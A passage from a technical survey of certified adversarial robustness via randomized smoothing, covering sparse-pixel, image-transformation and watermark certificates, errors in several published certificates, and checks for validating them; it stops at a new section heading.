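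This is an exact version of an earlier random method. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, show the base classifier a random selection of k pixels and hide the rest. If the attacker changes r of the d pixels, the altered pixels affect a vote only when the selection includes at least one of them. The vote shares therefore change by at most

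1 − C(d − r, k)/C(d, k),

where C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose k pixels from d. Showing more pixels improves accuracy but lowers the largest possible radius, a trade-off that *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) illustrates on four datasets.

Hiding pixels works better than replacing them with random values. *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) had certified L0 robustness by keeping each value with a fixed probability and otherwise replacing it with a different value chosen at random, so the noisy image doesn't show which values are original. Hiding pixels raised the median certificate from 4 to 8 pixels on MNIST and from 1 to 16 on ImageNet. On MNIST, attacks on the smoothed classifier had to change a median of 31 pixels, about four times the certified number.

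The exact version certifies somewhat less than the random one, especially on ImageNet. With 2,000 of ImageNet's 50,176 pixels visible in each copy, a unanimous vote gives the random method a radius of up to 17 pixels, apart from sampling error. The exact method has 25 groups, so its radius is at most 12. The random method's radius is larger because its selections overlap and one selection may include several altered pixels, so each further change affects fewer new votes. With separate groups, the attacker can place every change in a different group. But the exact method took at most 0.13 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card, while the random method took 16 seconds on four and had a 5% failure rate.

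Later work improved both kinds of L0 certificate. *Almost Tight L0-norm Certified Robustness of Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) derives a nearly optimal bound for random selections and can also guarantee that a label stays among the top k. Its certificates were substantially better than those converted from L2. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) introduces another exact method and compares it with random selections on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar dataset of clothing images.

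### Attacks in these metrics

Levine and Feizi knew of no practical attacks in the metrics with p between 0 and 1, and presented their defence as a precaution. They suggested that these metrics could describe a physical attack that changes some pixels completely and others slightly. However, a certificate for nine colour values is far too small to cover most objects that an attacker could place in front of a camera.

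Some of the tools for such attacks already exist. Wang, Yang and Deng (2021), in *A Hybrid First-Order Method for Nonconvex ℓp-Ball Constrained Optimization*, give an algorithm for optimising over Lp balls with p below 1. They name adversarial examples as a possible use, but their experiments cover other problems. Matyasko and Chau (2021), in *PDPGD*, present a fast attack that searches for the smallest successful change under several distances, including L0 and L1, the two ends of this range. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (February 2026) still covers only p ≥ 1. Without strong attacks, we cannot tell how far the certified radii fall short of the true ones.

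A fractional certificate can leave out effective L1 attacks. In *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026) limited how much an L1 attack could change any single value, which forced it to spread its changes over more of the image. Across 18 combinations of attack, network and dataset, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success under limits of 32/255 or less. In one CIFAR-10 experiment with an L1 budget of 4, an attack fooled an undefended network on 96.0% of images without the limit and on 92.7% with a limit of 16/255. If the limited attack uses its whole budget, its size in the summed L1/2 metric is at least 4/√(16/255), or about 16. An L1 certificate of radius 4 covers this attack, but no L1/2 certificate with α = 18 or even α = 30 can.

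## Rotation, blur and other image transformations

The certificates so far cover limited changes to pixel values or limited movement of brightness. Neither limit suits attacks that brighten, blur or rotate the whole picture. Adding 0.4 to every value of a 224 × 224 ImageNet picture leaves its contents easy to recognise but changes it by about 60,000 in L1 distance, far beyond the published L1 radii. According to *TSS*, random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an undefended ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to about 20%.

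A larger pixel radius would not help. A picture is less than 60,000 from plain mid-grey in L1 distance unless nearly all its pixels are close to black or white, so a classifier certified to that radius on most pictures would have to give them all the same label as the grey image.

The attacker in this example controls only the amount of brightening, so smoothing can randomise that one number instead of adding noise to each pixel.

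### Noise on the parameter

Let φ(x, α) be the result of transforming image x with parameter α. For brightness, φ(x, α) adds α to every pixel value. The smoothed classifier draws many random parameters z, runs the base classifier on each φ(x, z), and returns the most common prediction.

If the attacker submits φ(x, α), the base classifier receives φ(φ(x, α), z), a picture transformed twice. We can compare these votes with the votes for x if transforming twice has the same effect as transforming once with a combined parameter:

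φ(φ(x, α), β) = φ(x, γ),

where γ depends on α and β but not on the image. *TSS* calls such transformations resolvable. It also requires γ to be a smooth, one-to-one function of β, so that random noise on β gives γ a well-behaved density. A transformation is additive if γ = α + β, as it is for flow plans.

For an additive transformation, the attack only moves the centre of the noise from 0 to α, so the usual certificate applies with α as the attacker's change. In the general transfer rule, this is the case where the parameter is the code and K is 1.

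Suppose the system adds one Laplace number with scale b = 0.15 to all the values of a picture, and the lower bound on pA is 0.97. The radius is

−0.15·ln(2 × 0.03) ≈ 0.42,

so the label holds if the attacker brightens or darkens the whole picture by less than 0.42. On CIFAR-10, this corresponds to an L1 distance of almost 1,300. Independent noise on each value would need a scale of about 460 to certify the same brightening from the same votes. The number of pixels does not appear in the new formula, so the dimension limits on L∞ certificates do not apply.

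In exchange, the certificate covers only pictures in which every value changes by the same amount. It does not hold if the attacker brightens the picture and also alters a single pixel.

Ordinary image files can also break the addition rule, because they cut off values below 0 and above 1. Brightening a value of 0.8 by 0.4 gives 1.2, which the file stores as 1, and darkening it again by 0.4 gives 0.6. The brightness certificates in *TSS* assume no cut-off, so they may not cover an attack that saturates some pixels. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.4, the ImageNet classifier labelled 72.2% of unaltered pictures correctly and, under that assumption, had certificates against brightness changes of ±40% for nearly as many, 70.0%.

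Shifting the picture raises a similar problem at the edges. Shifts are additive if the pixels that leave one side return on the other. *TSS* treats shifts as additive even though it fills the gap with a reflection of the nearby pixels. With that padding, shifting a row (a, b, c) one step to the right and then back loses c. The published 50.0% certified accuracy for ImageNet shifts of up to 100 pixels is therefore valid only if the shifts wrap around. There are only about 31,000 whole-pixel shifts within that range, so one can also check each of them, which works with any padding. An earlier method that does this certified 43.2%.

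### Blur and one-sided noise

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that follow a bell curve. Blurring twice adds the squared widths of the curves, so blurs of width 3 and 4 combine to a blur of width 5. For the parameters to add, they must therefore be the squared widths rather than the widths. On a pixel grid, this rule is only approximate near the edges and for very narrow blurs.

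A blur parameter cannot be negative, so the noise has to be one-sided. Exponential noise with mean m has density (1/m)·e^(−z/m) for z ≥ 0. After the attacker blurs the picture by α, totals below α no longer occur, and every total above α is e^(α/m) times as likely as before. The probability of any label can therefore grow by at most that factor, and the same argument as for Laplace noise shows that the label holds for

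α < −m·ln(1 − pA + pB).

This is the Laplace formula with m in place of b. Exponential noise has a standard deviation of m and Laplace noise has one of √2·b, so at equal standard deviation the exponential radius is 41% larger. The gain comes from knowing that the attacker can move the parameter in only one direction. The table uses the formulas in *TSS* to compare radii at a standard deviation of 1, with pB = 1 − pA. A folded Gaussian is the absolute value of a Gaussian variable.

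| Noise | pA = 0.8 | pA = 0.9 | pA = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 0.84 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| Laplace | 0.65 | 1.14 | 2.77 |
| Uniform | 1.04 | 1.39 | 1.70 |
| Folded Gaussian | 1.01 | 1.61 | 3.15 |
| Exponential | 0.92 | 1.61 | 3.91 |

Exponential noise gives the largest radius only when pA is above about 0.9. It also blurs images less on average. At a standard deviation of 1, its mean is 1, compared with 1.32 for the folded Gaussian and 1.73 for uniform noise that starts at zero. In experiments at equal variance, exponential noise gave the largest average certified radius of the three on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

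The ImageNet experiments certified blurs up to six pixels wide, a squared width of 36. The next table shows how the mean of the noise affects the results. We can calculate the required pA from the radius formula.

| Mean of the noise | pA needed to certify 36 | Accuracy, unaltered pictures | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.96% | 63.4% | 0.0% |
| 10 | 98.6% | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 20 | 91.7% | 53.2% | 48.4% |

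An undefended classifier got about 8% of pictures right under blur attacks of this size.

### Contrast and combined transformations

Some transformations are resolvable but not additive. Suppose we add t to every value to change the brightness and then multiply by e^k to change the contrast. Doing this with (k₁, t₁) and then with (k₂, t₂) gives

e^(k₁ + k₂)·(x + t₁ + e^(−k₁)·t₂).

The contrast parameters add together, but the attacker's contrast change k₁ rescales the brightness noise that comes after it. The noise then has a different width for the original and the altered image, but the transfer rule requires the same width for both.

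*TSS* handles this in two steps, using Gaussian noise. It first bounds how far pA could fall if only the width of the brightness noise changed, then applies the ordinary certificate at the new width. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4 for both parameters and pA = 0.99. If the attacker brightens the picture by 0.4 and multiplies the contrast by 1.4, the change of width lowers the bound on pA to 0.986, which is still high enough to certify the label. If the attacker multiplies the contrast by 0.6 instead, the bound falls to 0.88, which is too low. Certifying the label would then require a pA of about 0.997.

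On ImageNet, 61.4% of images had certificates against contrast and brightness changes of ±40% each. The certificates can also cover blur and shifts, because these don't affect uniform changes in brightness and contrast. With all four transformations combined, certified accuracy was 32.8% for squared blur widths up to 10, shifts up to 10 pixels, and contrast and brightness changes of ±20%.

### Rotation and interpolation error

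Rotating a digital image twice by 15° gives a different image from rotating it once by 30°. After a rotation, most points of the pixel grid lie between the original pixels, so the software fills them in with weighted averages of the four nearest values. This interpolation alters the image slightly each time. A certificate derived from noise on the angle would not account for this difference. Scaling has the same problem.

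For such transformations, *TSS* goes back to noise on the pixels and uses the fact that a small rotation makes only a small pixel change:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles in the range and rotate the picture to each of them.
2. Smooth the classifier with Gaussian pixel noise at each of these N pictures. All must get the right label. Let R be the smallest of their L2 radii.
3. Compute an upper bound M on the L2 distance from any rotated picture in the range to the nearest of the N pictures.
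4. If M is below R, the label holds for every angle in the range.

The N certified balls then overlap along the whole path of rotated pictures, including their interpolation errors. An L1 certificate from Laplace noise would work the same way with M measured in L1. But rotation slightly changes most of the picture, and an L1 radius covers few such changes.

Step 3 has to cover infinitely many angles. It uses stratified sampling, which places n finer angles between each neighbouring pair of the N angles and computes the squared distance from each finer picture to the pair. A constant L limits how fast this squared distance can change with the angle. Between two finer angles h apart, the squared distance can therefore exceed the average of its two end values by at most L·h/2. The published formula allows for L·h, which is more than necessary. L is larger for pictures with strong local contrast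 far from the centre, where a rotation moves pixels furthest.

The finer angles take little compute because they require only image processing. On CIFAR-10, with N = 556 and n = 200, the system measured distances at about 110,000 angles in under two seconds per picture, but ran the smoothed classifier at only 556.

One false radius among the N is enough to invalidate the certificate. If each radius had a failure rate of 0.001, the bound on the total failure rate for 556 angles would be 0.56. Dividing the 0.001 among the angles keeps the total at or below 0.001 and, with 10,000 unanimous votes, shrinks the largest possible radius by only about 6%.

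*TSS* reports 30.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet for rotations within ±30°. The table compares this with accuracy under attacks that search for the worst parameters.

| ImageNet attack | Certified | Smoothed, attacked | Undefended, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation ±30°, brightness ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |
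| Scaling ±30%, brightness ±30% | 23.4% | 36.0% | 8.8% |

Under attacks that used only rotation, the smoothed classifier was just 0.8 percentage points more accurate than an undefended one, and under attacks that used only scaling it was less accurate. In the rotation experiment, the pixel noise had already lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures from 74.4% without a defence to 46.2%. The gain under attack was much larger when the attacker could also change the brightness. Certifying one ImageNet picture took between 200 and 2,000 seconds.

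The guarantee applies to pictures that software has rotated with this form of interpolation, after blacking out everything beyond the largest centred circle. Tilting the camera would give slightly different pixel values. To allow for imprecise attacks, *TSS* also certifies rotation and brightness changes combined with any further change of L2 size up to 0.05, and reaches 26.6% certified accuracy on ImageNet. But this allowance doesn't even cover the rounding errors from storing the rotated picture in steps of 1/255, which have an L2 size of about 0.4 over a whole ImageNet picture. To cover saved files, the user would need to round the rotated pictures in the same way or add the largest possible rounding error to M.

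Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020) had earlier applied randomized smoothing to rotations in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. *TSS* reports that their method certified 22% of CIFAR-10 images for rotations within ±30°, compared with 63.6% for the newer method. On ImageNet, their method certified 16%, but only against an attacker who draws the angle at random from a known distribution, not one who searches for the worst angle.

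### Transformations without a formula

Many real distortions, such as zoom blur or pixelation, have no convenient formula at all. Hao, Ying and colleagues (2022), in *GSmooth*, train a neural network to imitate the transformation. One part of this network encodes the parameter θ, another encodes the picture x, and a third turns the sum of the two codes into the transformed picture:

H(F₁(θ) + F₂(x)).

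The system adds noise to θ and also to the sum inside the network, with one noise value for each value of the image. This extra noise covers the difference between transforming twice and transforming once. If both noises are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the radius for the parameter is

(σ/2M\*)·(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

M\* plays the same role as K in the transfer rule. It is at least 1 and grows with the mismatch between the attacker's and the noise's effects on the code. Computing it requires maximizing over all permitted parameters, so a search that stops too early would make the radius too large. The formula also certifies the imitation rather than the real distortion. Hao and colleagues prove a bound on the effect of the difference between the two and argue that this effect is negligible in practice.

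*General Lipschitz* (Korzh, Pautov and colleagues, 2023) also handles resolvable transformations, but replaces the separate derivation for each one with a numerical procedure. The procedure estimates the fastest rate at which the winning class's probability could fall as the attacker's parameter changes, then adds up that rate along a path from no change to the full attack. If the probability would still be above one half at the end, the label holds along the whole path. For Gaussian noise on an additive parameter, this reproduces the standard radius.

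Korzh and colleagues compared the three methods on ImageNet. The table shows certified accuracy in per cent.

| Transformation | *General Lipschitz* | *TSS* | *GSmooth* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness ±0.4 | 69 | 68 | 67 |
| Gaussian blur | 59 | 59 | 0 |
| Shifts up to 56 pixels in each direction | 49 | 28 | 45 |
| Contrast and brightness ±40% | 62 | 59 | 62 |
| Brightness ±0.2 with shifts up to 56 pixels | 46 | 2 | – |

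The differences are small when only brightness or blur changes. The result for shifts is doubtful, because *TSS* reports 50.0% for shifts of up to 100 pixels, which include all the shifts in this comparison. The clearest gain is for brightness combined with shifts, but some other combinations remain difficult. Contrast changes of ±20% with shifts of up to 25 pixels left only 9% certified, because the noise often pushed the correct label below half the votes.

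The numerical procedure weakens the guarantee somewhat. Korzh and colleagues estimate the rate from random samples on a grid of parameters and interpolate between grid points. Finer estimates change their result very little. But the stated failure rate of 0.001 covers only the votes, so a strict certificate would also need to subtract a bound on the numerical error.

### Certified watermarks

Researchers have also used parameter noise for tasks other than image classification, such as checking invisible watermarks. An invisible watermark hides a message in a picture so that the owner can later prove where the picture came from. To check the watermark, a network reads the message, and the system accepts the picture if enough bits match. In *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) smooth this yes-or-no classification against affine transformations,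 which combine rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts.

The system adds Gaussian noise to the six coefficients of an affine transformation and certifies changes to them whose Euclidean length is below σ·Φ⁻¹(pA). On average, 98.77% of images had a certificate across two watermarking methods, two datasets and three noise levels.

The percentage is hard to interpret without a radius. A rotation by a small angle changes the coefficients by √2 times the angle in radians. With 100,000 samples and the largest noise, σ = 0.03, even a unanimous vote certifies a rotation of at most about 4.6°. At σ = 0.01, the limit is about 1.5°.

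The formula also assumes that coefficients add, but affine transformations combine by matrix multiplication. Combining I + A with I + B gives I + A + B plus a product of A and B. The attack therefore changes the shape of the noise as well as its centre, much as a contrast change rescales brightness noise. Interpolation adds another error. Both effects are small for small transformations, but a valid certificate has to bound them, and the radius contains no term for either.

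Training with affine noise also made the watermarks easier to forge. Zhang and colleagues forged them by copying the faint pattern from a user's pictures onto other pictures. The forgeries matched 65.6% of the message bits on average with ordinary training and 74.6% with affine noise. An additional training loss reduced the affine-noise figure to 67.7%.

### From one picture to a whole dataset

A system in use may receive pictures that are darker or more yellow than those in its test set, by amounts that vary from picture to picture. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Robustness Against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization*, bound the average accuracy in this situation. Their classifier transforms each picture once with a random parameter and returns the base classifier's label, instead of taking a vote over many transformed copies.

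Let ψ(r) be an upper bound on how much the probability of any outcome can change when the parameter moves by r. For Gaussian noise on an additive parameter, ψ(r) = erf(r/(2√2·σ)), where erf is the standard error function. The proof then goes as follows:

1. Pair each original picture with its shifted version, which has the same label.
2. If the shift in a pair has size r, the chance of a correct answer differs by at most ψ(r) between the two pictures.
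3. The overall accuracy therefore differs by at most the average of ψ(r) over all pairs.
4. Because ψ is concave, this average is at most ψ(ε), where ε is the average shift.

An average brightness shift of 0.05 can mean every picture shifts by 0.05, or one picture in eight shifts by 0.4 and the rest stay the same. The bound covers both cases and any case in between.

For Laplace noise, ψ(r) is 1 − e^(−r/(2b)). With b = 0.15, an average shift of 0.05 can lower accuracy by at most 15.4 percentage points. At the same standard deviation, the limit is 9.4 points for Gaussian noise and 6.8 for uniform noise. Laplace noise gives the weakest bound of the three because its density has a sharp peak, so even a small shift noticeably changes the distribution. Its large radii for nearly unanimous votes don't improve the bound, which does not use the votes for individual pictures.

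The smallest average shift that turns one dataset into the other is a Wasserstein distance in which probability moves between whole pictures. In Wasserstein smoothing, by contrast, W1 measures how far brightness moves between the pixels of one picture. The distance between two pictures is now the size of the transformation that turns one into the other, and it is infinite if no permitted transformation connects them or if their labels differ.

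Kumar and colleagues tested changes of colour, hue, and brightness with saturation on CIFAR-10. Their colour shift multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors, then divides the image by its largest value. The division keeps every value within range without clipping, so the parameters of successive shifts still add. The guaranteed accuracy was often higher than an undefended network's accuracy on the shifted images. Certifying the whole dataset took about as many samples as ordinary smoothing needs for a single image, but the result does not identify which images the classifier will get right.

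## Checking a transferred certificate

Several of the certificates above leave out an error term or use the wrong constant. These mistakes can't be detected from the accuracy figures, where an invalid radius usually looks like an unusually good result. The table lists seven checks, ordered so that each relies only on the ones above it.

| Check | Typical error | Test |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Target set | The attacker can make changes outside the certified set, such as a rotation with interpolation error | Measure the largest realistic change in the certified distance |
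| 2. Direction | The inequality bounds the source distance from below | Compare both distances for a change to one value and for an equal change to every value |
| 3. K | K comes from sampled pairs or from a formula for another norm | Search for a change that exceeds K, then check the proof |
| 4. Noise law | The code confuses σ with b, or the noise adapts to the image | Certify a classifier with a known boundary |
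| 5. Later processing | Clean pixels bypass the noise, or the system discards some votes | Swap the clean image, keep the noisy codes, and see whether the output changes; then count the votes |
| 6. Sampling | The same votes choose the label and estimate pA, or a model predicts the votes | Draw fresh votes for a random subset of images |
| 7. Reporting | The baseline is weak, or the radii come from two different classifiers | Recompute the baseline and the largest possible radius from the stated settings |

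A learned encoder without a proved constant fails the third check, however well it does in experiments, because a search that finds no change beyond K does not prove that K is an upper bound.

### A certificate smaller than the attack budget

*Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (Li, 2026) certifies language models that classify network traffic from features such as packet sizes and port numbers. In one dataset, the attacker controls 14 features and may change each by up to 0.05, which is an L∞ budget. Li adds Gaussian noise to these features, which gives an L2 certificate. The largest permitted change alters all 14 features by 0.05 and has an L2 size of 0.05·√14 ≈ 0.187, so an L2 radius of 0.05 does not cover the budget.

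Li points out this mismatch and reports certified accuracy at both radii. It falls from 76.2% at radius 0.05 to 69.4% at 0.187 for one model, and from 67.5% to 55.0% for another. The attack model also includes a budget of 0.15 per feature, which requires an L2 radius of 0.561. With σ = 0.25 and Li's 200 votes per sample, even a unanimous vote certifies a radius of only about 0.456, so no traffic sample can be certified against that budget.

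Some of the 14 features are yes-or-no flags. Switching a flag changes it by 1 in Li's scaling, which is again larger than any certified radius at σ = 0.25. Li argues that the certificate is conservative for flags, because an attacker within the radius cannot switch one. But Li also lists flags among the features an attacker can set precisely, so a realistic target set would include switched flags, which these certificates do not cover.

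For plain norm conversions, one formula settles the second check. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, show that an Lp radius r guarantees an Lq radius of only

min(1, d^(1/q − 1/p))·r.

Here d is the number of values the attacker can change.

### A test classifier for the noise scale

The quickest way to check the noise and the formula together is to run the certification code on a classifier with a known boundary. Suppose it looks at one pixel and returns label A unless the noisy value exceeds the original by more than 2. With Laplace noise of scale b = 1, label A gets 93.2% of the votes, and the tight formula gives a radius of 2, apart from sampling error.

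If only the formula uses σ = 1.41 in place of b, the code returns a radius of 2.83, which extends beyond the boundary. If only the noise generator uses σ, label A gets 87.8% of the votes and the code returns 1.41, which is valid but smaller than necessary. If both use σ, the radius is 2 again, but the noise is wider than the user intended.

The same test works after a transfer. A two-pixel image has a single flow between its pixels, so a threshold classifier on that flow should get a grid Wasserstein radius equal to its threshold.

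### Discarding uncertain votes

The system may process each noisy copy in any fixed way, such as by clipping or denoising it. If it discards copies, however, it reports each label's share of the remaining votes, and the smoothing formulas were not derived for such shares.

*AuditVotes* (2025), a defence for networks that classify graph nodes, discards noisy copies on which the base classifier has low confidence. Wrong votes tend to be less confident, so the filter raises the winning class's share of the vote, which the paper calls a "free lunch". Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026) show in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* that the resulting certified radius can be wrong.

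Their counterexample has a single input number and Gaussian noise with σ = 1. The base classifier has more than 90% confidence only when the noisy value is below −1, where it returns label 0, or above 1, where it returns label 1. The system discards everything in between. For the input −0.1, the probabilities are:

| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| Kept, label 0 | 0.184 |
| Kept, label 1 | 0.136 |
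| Discarded | 0.680 |

Label 0 has 0.184/0.320 = 57.6% of the kept votes, which the usual formula converts to a radius of 0.191. But by symmetry the two labels tie at input 0, and label 1 wins for any positive input, so the label changes at a distance of only 0.1.

The Gaussian formula limits how fast the probability of a fixed set of noisy inputs can change as the input moves. The noisy inputs that are kept with label 0 form such a set, with probability 0.184. The share, 0.576, is that probability divided by the retention rate, which also changes with the input, from 32% at −0.1 to 52% at −1. Between −0.1 and 0 the retention rate hardly changes, but dividing by 0.32 roughly triples every change in the numerator. The share falls to 50% about twice as fast as the formula allows.

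Khilji and colleagues prove that for any share of kept votes between 50% and 100%, some filter puts the boundary as close to the input as we like. Under Gaussian noise, we therefore can't prove any radius from this share unless we know something about the filter.

The repair leaves the classifier unchanged, because dividing every label's probability by the same retention rate doesn't affect their order. Let sA and sB be the joint probabilities that a noisy copy survives the filter and gets label A or B. The radius is

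(σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(sA) − Φ⁻¹(sB)).

In the example, this is ½·(−0.9 + 1.1) = 0.1, which equals the distance to the boundary. To estimate the joint probabilities, the system draws a fixed number of copies and includes the discarded ones in the denominator. It then computes two upper bounds on the strongest rival's probability and uses the smaller. One comes from the rivals' vote counts, and the other comes from the share of copies that the system either discards or assigns to the winner.

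The repaired radius can be much smaller. If the system keeps one copy in ten and the winning class gets 90% of those, sA is 0.09 and sB is at most 0.01, so the radius is 0.49σ instead of 1.28σ.

Gaussian certificates based on shares remain valid if the kept set is convex, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. A filter that keeps only noisy images with every value between 0 and 1 has a convex kept set. The filter in the counterexample does not, because it keeps two separate tails. For some non-convex kept sets, one can prove a limit on how widely the kept noise spreads, and a different formula then gives a valid radius from the shares.

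Khilji and colleagues also tested a CIFAR-10 network released with *AuditVotes*, with σ = 0.25 and a confidence threshold of 0.9. CIFAR-10.1 is a newer test set with the same classes. The table gives the percentage of images with the correct label and a radius above 0.5.

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter, shares of kept votes (invalid) | 60.1 | 44.1 |
| Filter, joint probabilities | 32.0 | 17.5 |
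| No filter | 39.2 | 24.0 |

With a valid radius, filtering does worse than not filtering, and not filtering also did better in a trial of nine thresholds. A separate experiment used a non-convex filter that allowed the other formula. At radius 0.2, smoothing without a filter certified 948 of 2,000 images, compared with 892 using the filter and that formula, and 725 using the filter and joint probabilities.

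### Filters under Laplace noise

For Laplace noise, whether the shares give a valid radius depends on the formula. The original Laplace argument applies directly to the joint probabilities sA and sB, so the label holds for

r < (b/2)·ln(sA/sB) = (b/2)·ln(pA/pB),

where pA and pB are now shares of the kept votes. Both shares have the same retention rate in the denominator, so it cancels. The ratio formula is therefore valid for every fixed filter, convex or not, and it needs only the kept votes. Under Gaussian noise the same shares prove nothing, because the ratio of two Gaussian densities has no upper limit.

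The tight formula does not survive in the same way. It limits the growth of everything except the winner, which now includes the discarded copies, so the valid version is

r < −b·ln(1 − sA + sB).

The tight formula can give too large a radius when it uses shares of the kept votes. For example, with the two-tailed filter, b = 1 and an input of −0.5, the winning class has 73.1% of the kept votes. The tight formula then gives a radius of 0.62, but the exact distance to the boundary is 0.5, which the ratio formula gives correctly.

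A convex filter does not fix this. Suppose the input is 0, b is 1, and the system discards noisy values above 2.69. The base classifier returns label A below 1.71 and label B between 1.71 and 2.69. Label A has 94.2% of the kept votes, and the tight formula gives a radius of 2.15, but label B already wins at an input of 2. The safe choice is the larger of the ratio radius from shares and the tight radius from joint probabilities. For uniform noise, the valid radius is λ·(sA − sB), which is the usual radius from shares multiplied by the retention rate.

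### Predicting the votes instead of drawing them

Some methods avoid the cost of sampling by predicting pA. Lin and colleagues do this in Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, which takes its name from an approximation technique and not from Laplace noise:

1. Run the network once on the clean image and compute how its last hidden layer responds to small pixel changes.
2. Treat the network as linear around the image, so that pixel noise becomes approximately Gaussian noise on the label scores. Add a term for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
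3. Approximate the resulting label probabilities by a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that add up to 1.
4. Draw 100,000 samples from the Dirichlet distribution, count how often the top label wins, and put a lower confidence bound on that frequency into the usual radius formula.

This takes 0.7 seconds per CIFAR-10 image instead of 9.8, and the reported L1 accuracy is far higher. The table compares this accuracy, in per cent, with that of ordinary Laplace smoothing at L1 radius 1.

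| Method | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Real votes, network trained without noise | 12.3 | 4.2 |
| Real votes, network trained with noise | 38.8 | 39.7 |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, network trained without noise | 82.0 | 63.1 |

Lin and colleagues support the method with a theorem that bounds the difference between the distributions in steps 2 and 3. The bound gets smaller as the spread of the label scores decreases, and they argue that this spread is small in the cases that matter most for certification. They derive the theory for Gaussian noise and leave other noise to future work.

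The theorem does not prove that the radius is a valid certificate for the real smoothed classifier. It covers only step 3, and its bound contains an unspecified constant that is not included in the radius calculation. It also assumes that the curvature of both densities stays bounded, but a density's curvature grows without limit as the density narrows. The confidence bound covers only the sampling in step 4, so more samples bring the estimate closer to the Dirichlet probability rather than to pA.

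Step 2 assumes small noise, but nothing bounds the resulting error. At σ = 0.5, a noise vector for a CIFAR-10 image has length about 28, over fifty times the L2 radius of 0.5 certified in most experiments. The surrogate also uses only the covariance of the noise, so it gives the same result for Laplace and uniform noise with equal covariance.

Lin and colleagues' L2 results suggest the error is large. At σ = 0.5, the surrogate gave 75.2% of CIFAR-10 images the right label and a radius of at least 1, which requires a pA of at least 97.7%. With 100,000 real votes, networks trained without noise reached that radius on none of the images. If both results come from the same network, as the comparison implies, the surrogate overstates pA for nearly all of these images. The surrogate's L1 figures are therefore estimates and should not be listed in a table beside certified accuracy.

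Deploying the surrogate itself as the classifier would not help, because it recalculates the distribution from each image, which breaks the condition that the noise be the same at every input.

In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) also predict pA but correct the prediction using real votes. They train a copy of the network to predict vote shares from the clean image. On a separate calibration set, they draw real votes and measure how far each prediction exceeds the lower confidence bound on the true share. They choose an offset at least as large as nearly all of these differences and subtract it from every later prediction. For a new image from the same distribution, the result is a lower bound on pA that holds with a stated probability, which allows for errors in both the sampling and the predictions. Certified accuracy came within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary sampling,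 and after about 100,000 images the method saves as much computation as its training used.

The experiments use Gaussian noise, but the calibration would work the same way for Laplace noise. The guarantee is that the smoothed classifier keeps its label when an attacker alters the image, but the calibration set contains no altered images. If the system also uses the surrogate to label the altered image, the surrogate may return a different label, so protection still requires real votes on the image the system receives.

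### Searching for a counterexample

One altered image within the radius that gets a different label disproves a certificate. Standard attacks on test images may miss such cases, so Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, build harder ones called canaries. They take training images close to the decision boundary, replace each label with the most likely wrong one, and train the network on them. An attack then searches for a small change to each canary that restores its original label.

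On a CIFAR-10 network with adversarial training and 1% canaries, this attack succeeded on 91.1% of the canaries the network had learned. A standard attack with the same budget succeeded on 36.8% of ordinary images. For certified defences, Jung and Szyller compare the radii of canaries with those of ordinary images and search inside each radius for a counterexample. A small radius on a canary does not violate the certificate. The method requires retraining, so it tests a training recipe rather than an existing network.

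Confirming a label change in a smoothed classifier requires both labels to be statistically certain, since a close vote can change by chance. Khilji and colleagues therefore drew fresh samples for the images before and after each suspected change in the *AuditVotes* network. Of the 128 images they searched, 12 had a confirmed change inside the stated radius, at distances of 86% to 99% of a lower bound on that radius. A search limited to half the radius would have found none of these changes.

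### What to report

A paper that proposes a new transfer should compare it with plain conversion, using the best formula for the noise and the same number of votes. It should also train the baseline network on the baseline's own noise. Li's method adds noise only to the features an attacker controls. On one dataset it certified 76% of samples, compared with 4% for noise on every feature, but both results used a network trained only on the selective noise. Training with noise on every feature raised the baseline to 57%. On another dataset, the baseline trained this way certified 99% of samples and Li's method certified 82%.

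Papers should report accuracy on unaltered images alongside certified accuracy and count abstentions as failures. From the confidence level and the number of votes, a reader can compute the largest possible radius and spot any claim that exceeds it. Li repeated the certification with 1,000 votes instead of 200, which raised certified accuracy by at most 4.1 percentage points and showed that the small sample was not the main limitation.

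The reported computation should include the network runs that choose the label as well as those that certify it. Cullen and colleagues ask for memory use and the potential for parallel computation to be reported along with running time. Smoothing needs many network runs, but they can be split across processors, whereas methods that propagate bounds through the network may need only one pass but a lot of memory. An annual competition compares bound-propagation verifiers on common hardware, but it does not include smoothing.

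Cullen and colleagues add that a radius of 2 means little to a user who doesn't know whether other natural images lie within that distance. Anyone reporting a transferred certificate can at least describe what changes fall within the radius, for example by giving the number of pixels an attacker may change completely.

### Whether certification implies security

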